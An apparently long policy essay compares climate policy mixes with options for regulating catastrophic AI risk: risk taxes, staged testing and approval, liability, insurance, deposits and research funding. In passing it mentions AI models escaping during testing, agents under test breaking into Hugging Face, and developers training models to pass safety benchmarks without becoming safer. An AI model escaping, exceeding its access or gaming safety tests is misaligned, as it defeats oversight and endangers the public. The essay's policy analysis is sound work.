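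In the main version of Fischer and colleagues' model, research support accounts for at least 80% of the gain from correcting spillovers. The best learning subsidy is 4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power but only 0.7 cents for wind and similar sources, well below the 2.3-cent federal tax credit those sources received at the time. In almost all the scenarios, the best policy spends no more on deploying wind and similar sources than on researching them. Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate that six European countries spent more than 150 times as much on deploying renewables as on researching them.

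Subsidies for renewable electricity can also undermine the rest of a package. They lower the price of electricity, which gives buyers even less reason to invest in efficiency that they already undervalue. Resources for the Future, where Fischer worked, notes in a research summary that energy demand is ten times as large as renewable supply. A small mistake about demand can therefore matter more than a large mistake about renewable supply.

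Fischer and colleagues tested a package modelled on the European Union's targets for 2020. It combined the 40% emissions cut with a 20% share of renewables and a 10% improvement in energy efficiency, both required from the start. The package cost almost twice as much as the emissions price alone, even in the version of the model where spillovers and undervalued efficiency justify some extra support. The two added targets were close to the best levels for the later period, but roughly double the best levels for the first five years, which were a renewables share of about 11% and an efficiency improvement of about 5%. Adding the best research subsidy cut the package's cost by over 10%, which still left it much more expensive than the emissions price alone.

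A package with a research subsidy, an efficiency target and a slowly rising renewables requirement, but no emissions price, cost 68% more than an emissions price alone. It was still cheaper than the European-style package, which had an emissions price but other targets that were too high too soon. An appraisal that lists only a package's instruments would not show how the level and timing of its targets affect its cost.

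The cost gap between a price and a rule was also less stable than the 2008 ranking suggests. The tradable emissions standard cost 41% more than the price in the earlier model, but less than 1% more in the new one when buyers valued efficiency correctly. Both models assume that companies foresee future prices and that the government can set each policy's strength precisely, so the savings from the best packages are upper limits.

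### Looking for large cuts in the record

*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) is a retrospective study of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. An algorithm first searched each country's buildings, electricity, industry and transport sectors for sudden falls in emissions relative to a control group of other countries, after allowing for economic output, population, weather and national trends. The researchers then checked which policies had come into force within about two years of each fall. Most evaluations work in the opposite direction, starting with a policy and looking for its effect.

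The algorithm found 69 large falls, averaging 19.4%. Of these, 63 had at least one new or tightened policy nearby, and about 70% matched two or more. The method can detect only falls of at least 4.5% to 13%, depending on the case, so many of the other policies may have had effects too small to detect.

Most instruments coincided with larger falls in emissions when they were part of a mix. In buildings, for example, emissions fell by about 32% on average when a ban or phase-out came with other policies and by about 13% when it came alone. The exception was taxation, which produced falls about as large alone as in a mix, or larger, in all four sectors. This is consistent with the models' ranking of prices as the best single instrument, although the study measured emissions and not costs. However, the team found no large fall linked to pricing in the electricity sectors of developing countries.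 The OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes the inconsistent results there partly to prices that were too low.

The same OECD summary presents the advantage of mixes as a general rule. The OECD supplied the policy data and employs one of the study's authors, so its summary is not an independent check. Stechemesser and colleagues are more careful, and say they cannot rule out in general the critics' argument that overlapping instruments may do no better than a single one. In a given mix, one policy might produce most of the effect while another weakens it.

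Emissions from British electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, and earlier research attributed most of the drop to a minimum carbon price that began in 2013. But the government had also tightened air pollution standards, supported renewables and announced the end of coal power. The study can show that emissions fell while all these policies were in place, but not how much each contributed.

Chance could also produce many of the matches with mixes. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, there would be about 0.37 a year in each sector of each country. A window from two years before a random year to two years after it would then contain 1.8 policies on average, and more than half of such windows would contain at least two. This calculation is rough, because governments adopt policies in clusters and have become more active over time, but it makes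 the 70% figure weak evidence that mixes work better. The comparison of sizes is also weak, because it leaves out every mix that failed to produce a large fall.

Even a reliable difference in size would not prove that the instruments reinforce each other. If the policies that accompanied bans in buildings would have cut emissions by 19% without the bans, the 32% fall is just the sum of 13% and 19%, and the interaction effect is zero. The mix may also have cost more than it was worth. Stechemesser and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as the typical effect of any instrument, and say that comparing the full costs and benefits of mixes is still a major task for research.

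### From carbon to AI

The lesson about policy strength carries over to AI most easily because it does not depend on anything particular to carbon. An audit rule and a tax might each be worthwhile at moderate strength but wasteful together at full strength, so an analyst should test several strengths of each instrument. The analyst should also judge research funding both on its own and as an addition to other policies, because the climate models produced opposite results in those two cases.

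The ranking of instruments carries over less well to AI. Fischer and Newell could set every policy to cut emissions by exactly 4.8% because a ton of carbon dioxide is the same under a tax as under a subsidy. The matching quantity for AI would be the hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Nobody can measure this directly, so an analyst would have to estimate how much a tax, an audit rule or a grant reduces it, and errors in those estimates could easily be larger than the differences in cost between the policies.

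Carbon dioxide also does its damage gradually, so the models can treat a ton avoided in ten years much like a ton avoided today. The research subsidy ranked last even though the models fully counted its late cuts. Relying on research alone could be an even worse choice for AI, because a safety method that arrives in five years is no help against an irreversible catastrophe in the second year.

An emissions price works quickly only because power companies already know how to burn gas instead of coal. If developers don't know how to make a powerful model safe, a price can lead them to delay the model, restrict it or pay the price, but they still won't know how to make it safe. AI safety may then be closer to the breakthrough case that Fischer and Newell left out, in which research is worth more. It is also unclear whether safety research, like clean energy, will eventually attract companies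 without further help, since safer models would have to become the more profitable ones.

Stechemesser and colleagues' study would be even harder to repeat for AI safety. It needs a control group, but one country's law can change the models that companies sell in all the others. It also needs an outcome that visibly changes. If a law halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would rise from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the law had worked. Analysts could count smaller incidents instead, but a law that requires companies to report incidents will raise the recorded number even if it makes AI safer.

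## Pricing AI risk, alone and with testing rules

An emissions price was the cheapest single instrument in the climate models. The nearest equivalent for AI is a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity causes outsiders. How well such a tax works depends on who estimates the harm and when the developer pays.

### A tax on expected harm

Suppose a developer spends x on safety, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, and D is the damage the accident would do to other people. The tax is then

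T = p(x)·D

and the developer tries to keep x + p(x)·D as low as possible, which is also the total cost to society. In an invented example, a release has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, so the tax is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million and halves the chance saves $50 million in tax, and the developer buys it. A second $30 million safeguard that cuts the chance from 1% to 0.6% would save only $20 million, so the developer rightly declines it. A flat charge of $100 million per release would give the developer no reason to buy either one.

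As before, the expected harm of every release is difficult to estimate. Faivre and Cen (2026) call the probability and expected harm of frontier catastrophes inherently speculative in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes. If estimates of the chance in the example ran from 0.2% to 20%, the tax could be anything from $10 million to $1 billion. A flat tax on computing power avoids the estimate, but developers would reduce their tax by using less computing power, not by adding safeguards.

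An ex-post tax, which charges for damage after it happens and works much like legal liability, removes the need for a forecast. But a company with $1 billion in assets cannot pay for $5 billion of damage. In the example, its expected payment is only $20 million. The first safeguard costs $30 million and would reduce that expected payment by $10 million, so the company no longer buys it.

A tax charged after the harm (an ex-post tax) cannot put a price on extinction, however rich the developer is, because nobody would be left to collect or pay it. Only a tax charged in advance (an ex-ante tax) can, but setting it would require a money value for everyone's death.

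### When developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in a preprint, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that a tax can fail even when the developer can pay in full. In their model, one developer has already built an algorithm. In each of two periods, the developer sets a price and decides how many people may use the algorithm. When households decide whether to buy, they consider harm to themselves but not the harm their use does to others. If the developer sells to a limited group in the first period, which the paper calls beta testing, everyone may learn before the second period how harmful the algorithm is. A larger test makes this more likely.

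Without regulation, the developer releases too widely because it bears little or none of the harm to outsiders. It is also more optimistic about that harm than the regulator, which cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

This example uses invented figures that fit the model. Twelve million people would each pay $100 per period for a product that either is harmless to outsiders or does them $200 of harm per user per period. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the product is harmful, so it expects $160 of harm and a net loss of $60 per user. The developer puts the chance at 25% and expects $50 of harm. A test on m million people reveals whether the product is harmful with probability √(m/4), so a test on four million people is certain to reveal it.

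By the regulator's estimate, the test costs $60 million for every million testers. If it shows that the product is harmless, everyone can use it in the second period, for a gain of $1.2 billion. The expected net benefit in millions of dollars is

W = 0.2 × 1,200 × √(m/4) − 60m

which is highest, at $60 million, with one million testers. Guerreiro and colleagues give the general solution as

μ = κ·(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

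where μ is the best number of testers, N the population and κ the number of testers that guarantees an answer, which is also the most that μ can be. The exponent α, which is ½ in the example, describes how the chance of an answer rises with the size of the test. Λ is the expected later gain per user from knowing the answer, divided by the expected loss from exposing one more person now. Here it is $20/$60, or one third.

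Suppose the government charges the developer for all the harm that occurs. The developer expects to pay $50 per user and earn $100, so it releases the product to all 12 million people immediately. The regulator expects this to lose $720 million in the first period, while the knowledge gained is worth only $240 million. The tax would charge the right amount afterwards, but the developer decides beforehand, using its own estimate of the odds. If the developer and regulator agreed on the odds, the same tax would lead to the best outcome.

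Agreement between the developer and the regulator does not help if the developer has limited funds. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by capping the tax in each period at that period's sales revenue. With this cap, a developer in the example that shared the regulator's 80% estimate would expect to pay 80% of $100, or $80 per user, and would still release to everyone.

An ex-ante tax works better but still fails. The regulator charges $160 per user in the first period and, in the second, the harm it expects given the test results. The developer now loses $60 on every tester, just as society does. But the developer thinks the test has a 75% chance of clearing the product, while the regulator thinks 20%, so the developer values the test too highly and recruits four million testers. This larger test costs $240 million and is worth the same amount, so the $60 million gain disappears.

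The regulator could correct this with an extra charge that rises with the developer's optimism. Guerreiro and colleagues derive such a charge and show that it works if the regulator knows what the developer believes. But developers that admit to being optimistic would pay more, so they all have a reason to claim to be worried. A single rate for all developers does not solve the problem either. In the example, a first-period tax of $325 per user would reduce this developer's testers to one million, but under the same tax a developer that put the chance of harm at 50% would recruit only about 440,000.

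### Testing followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. If expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. If it is high, the regulator limits the number of users in the first period, then uses the results to decide whether to approve the product or order its withdrawal.

In the example, the regulator allows one million users. The 25% developer and the 50% developer both want to sell to more than that at $100 each, so both use the full allowance. The regulator therefore does not need to know what either believes. The rule also works when developers have limited funds, because it does not depend on anyone paying for damage.

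The result is the best possible only under the regulator's beliefs, which the paper uses to measure welfare. If the developer's 25% estimate were correct, immediate release would be worth $1.5 billion over the two periods and the two-stage rule only $500 million, so the regulator's mistake would cost society $1 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for realised harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree, and the government can make developers pay.

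The model also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a test on a twelfth of the population does a twelfth of the harm. This is plausible for fraud or misinformation, but much less so for an AI model that could escape during testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. If one copy is enough to cause a catastrophe, a small test can carry nearly the full risk. When a release cannot be reversed, the paper's rule becomes a decision to permit or forbid it.

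Some of this testing may already belong in the baseline. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, as a real example of the limited testing they describe.

### A package or a better rule?

The two stages depend on each other. Without a test, the regulator in the example would keep the product off the market permanently and gain nothing. If it had the test but no power to refuse, an optimistic developer would release the product even after the test had shown it to be harmful. Both stages are regulation, and a single agency could run them under a single law, although one could also call them a package of two instruments.

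Adding a tax would not improve decisions in this model, because the rule already produces the best ones. The tax would raise revenue, but collecting it would cost money. The paper therefore supports a better rule more than combining a rule with a tax.

The comparison depends on what counts as a tax. The taxes that fail charge the same amount for each additional user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could match the two-stage rule if it jumped suddenly, confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the best choice. But the regulator would first have to work out the same limits as under the rule, so such a tax is in effect a rule with a financial penalty.

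The case for a package is stronger if developers also choose what kind of model to build. In an earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023, revised in 2024), the developer chooses how far to go beyond existing technology, and going further makes the harm more uncertain. Testing and approval then no longer guarantee the best outcome, because the developer may choose the wrong level of innovation before the regulator sees the product. The 2026 version reaches the optimum partly because it takes the product as given. Another instrument could influence how far the developer innovates, but setting a tax for that purpose would raise the same disagreement about harm.

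### Taxes compared with limits on use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how companies in many sectors adopt a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause a disaster. In the model, society learns about this risk over time, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption, since there is more to lose. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly. A policy that treats every sector alike helps, but it generally cannot produce the best pattern of adoption.

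In an invented example, using an AI system for translation brings a company $30 million and causes $5 million of expected harm to others, while using it to run a power grid brings $50 million and causes $70 million of expected harm. A uniform tax would have to exceed $50 million to stop the grid use, and would then stop the translation use too. Separate taxes of $5 million and $70 million would stop only the grid use, as would a ban on it. The ban requires less information, since the regulator only has to know that the harm exceeds $50 million. A tax alongside the ban could still discourage careless use in the sectors that remain open.

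The case for delaying AI adoption depends on how people learn about its risks. Guerreiro and colleagues note that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology, which favours delay. They contrast this with work by the economist Joshua Gans, in which society learns by using AI, so faster adoption can be justified if it is reversible. The first assumption fits risks that research can reveal without adoption, while the second fits risks that appear only when millions of people use a system.

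### Liability and safety standards together

Steven Shavell's 1984 paper *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* gives the classic argument for combining a price with a rule. Liability makes companies pay for harm, but some cannot pay in full and others escape being sued. A regulator can require a minimum level of safety in advance, but it sets one standard for all companies because it does not know how much harm each could do. The two instruments have different weaknesses, and Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

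Suppose two developers each face an accident risk of 10%/(1 + x), where x is their safety spending in millions of dollars. An accident would do $1 billion of damage at the small developer and $4 billion at the large one. The small developer could pay only $250 million of that, while the large one could pay in full. Ideally, the small developer would spend $9 million on safety and the large one $19 million.

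| Policy | Small developer spends | Large developer spends | Total safety spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $4 million | $19 million | $63 million |
| Best standard alone | $15 million | $15 million | $61 million |
| Liability with the same standard | $15 million | $19 million | $60 million |
| Liability with a lower standard | $9 million | $19 million | $58 million |

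Under liability alone, the small developer spends too little because it ignores damage it could not pay for. Under a standard alone, the regulator has to compromise between the two companies. With both, liability is enough to make the large developer spend adequately, so the regulator can set the standard to suit the small one. The best standard falls from $15 million to $9 million, so a regulator that added liability without lowering its standard would lose part of the benefit.

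In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation: Substitutes or Complements?* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson argue that governments can use liability and safety regulation together, contrary to the common view that they must choose one. They study negligence, under which a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care, and assume that companies cannot be sure how much care the court will require. This uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care, which a safety standard can correct. Like Shavell, they conclude that the standard should be lower when liability is also in force.

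For example, suppose a test costs $2 million and reduces expected harm from $10 million to $7 million. The test is worth doing because it prevents $3 million in expected harm. If a court would find the company negligent 30% of the time without the test and 20% of the time with it, the company's expected payment falls from $3 million to $1.4 million. That saves the company only $1.6 million, so it skips the test. But if the court's finding would depend entirely on whether the company ran the test, testing would save the company the full $10 million, and it would pay up to that much for a test worth $3 million. A standard can correct the underspending in the first case but not the overspending in the second.

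Kolstad and his colleagues call the two instruments complements because each can make up for the other's failures. They can still be substitutes when measured by the interaction effect. With no policy and no safety spending, the two developers in the table would cause $500 million of expected harm. Compared with that baseline, liability alone is worth $437 million, the best standard alone about $439 million and the best combination $442 million. The interaction effect is about −$434 million because either instrument alone prevents most of the harm. The combination is still the best option if running the standard costs less than the $5 million of benefit it adds to liability alone.

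For AI, the case for combining liability with a standard is strongest where developers could do far more damage than they can pay for. But neither paper solves the problem of extinction. No one could collect damages afterward, and a standard works only if the regulator knows which precautions reduce the risk.

### Compulsory insurance with deep cover

Insurance can replace a payment after the harm with one made in advance. A developer that cannot pay for $2 billion of damage may still afford a yearly premium, which depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the developer's. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore list compulsory insurance among the measures that can improve on liability when developers have limited funds.

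*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares two versions of mandatory insurance for AI companies. The weaker version requires many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, known as captives. The stronger version applies only to a few frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks. It requires cover of about $2 billion or more, forbids insurers to exclude threats such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and bars captives.

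The main objection is that nobody may be willing to sell such a policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the insured sum, but none to offer much more than $500 million. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. If insurers charged 8% for $2 billion of cover, the premium would be $160 million a year. That price would include a large margin for uncertainty, so it would not mean that insurers put the chance of a disaster at 8%.

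Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry provide cover jointly if they do not. Both arrangements have precedents in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which holds a monopoly on some of the cover that plants must carry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the findings. Critics complain that insurers cannot price unprecedented risks, and Trout replies that neither markets nor governments foresaw the attacks of September 2001 or the long lockdowns of the pandemic. The comparison with governments is fair, but insurers' premiums could still be inaccurate.

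Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and higher prices for riskier companies outweigh this effect. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays for safety improvements may lose the safer customer to a cheaper rival, which is one reason Trout prefers a mutual or monopoly insurer. But under negligence rules, a monopoly insurer may gain by keeping industry standards low, since courts often judge companies against normal practice. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, avoids that problem.

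Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, although he says it did not fund the paper. His evidence comes from other industries, and no insurer has yet shown that it can reduce catastrophic AI risk. Even a $2 billion policy gives no incentive to prevent damage beyond $2 billion if the developer has no other assets. Compulsory insurance could therefore strengthen a testing rule, particularly if insurers employed their own inspectors, but it could not replace one for the largest disasters.

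### A deposit for certification

A forfeitable deposit is a simpler way to enforce a testing rule with a financial penalty. The developer pays a sum to the government or into a neutral account before it deploys a system. It gets the money back when an approved body certifies the system, and loses it if it deploys without the certificate. Because the developer has already paid, it cannot avoid the penalty by going bankrupt.

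The deposit deters a developer that cares about expected profit if

q·F > G

where F is the deposit, q the chance that the government discovers an uncertified deployment, and G what the developer gains by skipping certification. If skipping it would bring $60 million and the chance of discovery is 30%, the deposit must exceed $200 million. Illinois's maximum fine of $3 million would cost the same developer only $0.9 million on average. The deposit is much cheaper for a developer that complies. If it borrows the $200 million at 8%, earns 4% on the deposit and gets it back after six months, it pays $4 million.

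One objection is that small companies could not raise the money. A government could accept a bank guarantee, although a financially weak company would pay more for one, or set smaller deposits for less capable systems. Developers may also fear that officials will delay certification while holding their money. A deadline and a right of appeal would partly address this. Use inside the company is a harder problem because an agency has a low chance of discovering it. At a 5% chance of discovery, the deposit in the example would have to exceed $1.2 billion.

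The deposit also penalizes noncompliance rather than harm, so a developer gets its money back even if its certified system causes a disaster. The government could hold part of the deposit for several years to pay for damage, which would add some liability but increase the cost of complying. In its simple form, the deposit has almost no value without a good certification rule, and the rule may have little value without a penalty that developers fear. The interaction effect is therefore likely to be positive, unlike that between liability and standards in the earlier example.

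### The taxes under discussion

Most of the AI taxes that politicians are discussing do not tax catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen describe a Virginia tax tied to data centres' electricity use, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. They identify three purposes for such taxes: discouraging harm, sharing out gains and paying for oversight. A tax that serves one of these purposes well can serve another badly.

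For risks from the largest models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxes on unusually high profits. These would fall on the companies that gain most, but would not distinguish safe products from dangerous ones. If two models each earn $100 million, but one causes $5 million of expected harm and the other $80 million, their developers would pay the same tax. A tax on each unit of text that a model processes would miss the training of new models and could encourage companies to move work to where the tax doesn't apply.

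A more targeted design would reduce the tax for systems that pass safety benchmarks. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may learn to pass the test without making their systems safer. Suppose the tax reduction is worth $50 million, real improvements cost $40 million and training the model to do well on the test costs $5 million. The developer will train for the test unless independent testers can detect it. This kind of tax therefore needs a testing rule to work, and a government with a reliable test could also require companies to pass it.

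Critics also argue that a tax lets companies pay for permission to do harm, and that it may slow useful innovation or drive AI work abroad. Faivre and Cen reply that pricing an activity without banning it can be an advantage, and that governments can adjust rates and coordinate with other countries. Their reply is convincing for electricity use, where a little more or less makes a small difference, but weaker for irreversible harm. They present taxes as an addition to other AI rules, not a replacement.

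Their practical arguments for taxes are stronger. Governments already have tax offices and auditors, and the United States Congress can pass some tax laws by a simple majority when other bills would need more votes. A tax can also pay for the staff that testing rules require. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models. A 0.1% levy on $10 billion of AI revenue would raise the same amount. A levy that small would hardly change what developers do, so its value would depend almost entirely on whether the extra inspectors found dangerous models and had the power to stop them.

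## Paying for safety research

Governments could also spend such a levy on safety research, which companies neglect partly because rivals can copy the results. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the appropriability problem. He also notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave the team only 1% to 2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

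### Research that nobody has to use

Public funding can produce the missing knowledge, but a published method protects people only if developers use it. Volvo in effect gave its three-point seat belt to the whole car industry in 1959. According to Arbel, American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal.

The same problem arises with the developer in an earlier example, which had $1 billion in assets and turned down a $30 million safeguard. Suppose the government had paid $10 million for the research behind that safeguard. Using it on one release would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the developer would spend $30 million to save only $10 million in expected payments. It therefore does not use the safeguard, and the research money is wasted. A rule requiring the best available safeguard would achieve nothing without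 the research, because there would be no safeguard to require. Together, the research and the rule are worth $50 million − $30 million − $10 million = $10 million. Research alone loses $10 million and the rule alone gains nothing, so the interaction effect is +$20 million.

Research can help even without a rule if it makes safeguards cheap enough. If using the safeguard cost $5 million, the same developer would adopt it to save its own $10 million.

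### How much would be worth spending?

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a statistical life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

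This sum shows what people would pay to remove the whole risk, not how much of it research can remove. Jones therefore derives a condition for the best level of spending:

s/(1 − s) = η·δ·v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v. Their product is 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 2% of GDP.

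His full model makes the risk depend on spending x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk δ₀ is 1%, and it occurs once, after ten years. Jones assumes that research can remove at most half of this risk (φ = 0.5). He sets the effectiveness of spending, α, so that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He chose this value rather than estimating it from evidence.

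| Assumptions in the January 2025 draft | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations also count | 29.5% |
| Spending one-fifth as effective | 0% |

Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, but it was zero in 33.1% of them. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the best share was zero in 12.8% of the runs. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not the odds that spending is worthwhile.

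The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 using Jones's figure of $56,000 a year. According to his formula, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The draft appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's.

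If the calculation includes all ten years of cost, the first dollar spent at the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best amount is zero. Large spending is then justified only if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with his other assumptions unchanged, the best share is about 8% of GDP.

Counting future generations matters more after this correction. In the draft, it raises an already large budget, but here whether to spend anything at all depends on it. Jones counts as many future people as are alive now and values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American today, which he describes as tripling the value at stake. The first dollar then returns about $1.27 even at a 1% risk, and the best share to spend is just under 3%.

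Jones wrote in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the scenarios. This wording is more cautious than in the draft, where the spending was described as optimal.

Low effectiveness is a problem under either calculation. Even in the draft, the best amount to spend falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective as assumed, which could happen if developers applied only a fifth of the research results. Whether the research is worth funding could therefore depend on having a rule that makes developers apply it.

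A small programme is easier to justify than one costing 1 per cent of GDP. In America, 1 per cent of GDP is about $290 billion a year, 29,000 times what Congress provided for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2026. A $1 billion programme would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million, counting only American lives at $10 million each. The most promising projects might well achieve that, even if there are too few good researchers to use hundreds of billions of dollars. A RAND study of research spending also uses this break-even approach.

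### Subsidies compared with audits and fines

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own training before competing for customers.

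The provider may do too little because the fee gives it only part of what its training is worth to the agencies. Suppose the agencies pay by subscription and do some training themselves. The provider's training is then the following fraction of the amount that would be best for the industry's total profit:

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

In Tsoy's model, φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ describes how well its general training carries over to the agencies' particular tasks. If both are one half, the provider does only a quarter of the best amount of general training. Each agency, by contrast, trains more than is best for the industry's profit, because safer chatbots also help it win customers from other agencies.

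Whether a subsidy raises total safety depends on which company receives it. Suppose each agency wants a total safety level of 100 and the provider supplies 60, so the agency adds 40. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 80, the agency adds only 20 and the total stays at 100. Subsidizing the agencies instead would raise the total. If the provider already supplies all the safety and the agencies add none, the subsidy should go to the provider.

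An audit that enforces a minimum on the provider can have the same weakness, since a minimum of 80 in this example would also leave the total at 100. A minimum above 100 on the finished chatbot raises safety. Fines also raise safety by making each accident more expensive. Audits and fines need little public money but reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers fund them.

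Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement. Companies in the model care about safety because they pay for accidents, but a company would not pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe. The model therefore helps with choosing policies for unreliable chatbots, but it can't show whether subsidies prevent disasters better than audits do.

### Funding developers in a race

Public money can also make a race more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, were early to model this. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety:

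p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the computing power used for performance and safety, p is performance, and s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe.

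When developers are identical, a higher price for computing power improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, let α and β both be one half and θ be 2. If a lower price leads developers to use four times as much computing power for both performance and safety, performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by four. Odds of 9 to 1 therefore become 4.5 to 1, and the chance of a safe outcome drops from 90% to about 82%. If θ were one half instead, the same increase in computing power would raise the chance to about 93%.

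A small subsidy to one developer can lower safety, because its rivals stay in the race and may cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy can raise safety, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can put safety first. Jensen and colleagues find that even helping a developer that is somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome worse. They checked these results by computer at many settings but did not prove them mathematically.

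*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, more companies make the race faster and more dangerous. Giving every company more resources always makes artificial general intelligence arrive sooner. It also reduces the risk when the number of companies is below a critical level and companies expect to benefit from success. Above that level, they race even though they expect success to do more harm than good, and extra resources increase the risk.

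Restricting computing power can therefore backfire when there are few companies, because they have less to spend on safety. In an article from the researchers' university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The article also describes a public AI project that puts safety first, which could lead private competitors to be more careful. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not identify the critical number of companies for the real industry, so a government could not tell from their model whether today's market is above or below it.

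Even compulsory safety spending may do little while a race continues. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing laboratories. Requiring each laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule on speed. Five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 60% faster, partly because half of the original learning did not depend on computing power. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies may keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

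### Where the computing power comes from

Safety research needs chips that developers could otherwise use to serve customers or build more powerful models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking chips from each of these uses. The modeled developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety research. The developer takes 18 months to go from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The assumed chance of catastrophe during that period is 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats this figure as a judgment, not an estimate, and also tests 25%.

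Moving chips from customers to safety research reduces customers' service but does not delay any model. Moving them from capability research instead slows development, which gives safety researchers more time before each new model but also leaves people exposed to each dangerous model for longer. It also delays the end of capability research, when its chips could go to customers.

Whether it is cheaper to take the extra safety chips from customers or from capability research depends on how many of those freed chips customers can use. Taking them from customers is cheaper only if customers would end up with more than 63.5% of all computing power. Customers would have 95% if they could use every freed chip and 45% if they could use none.

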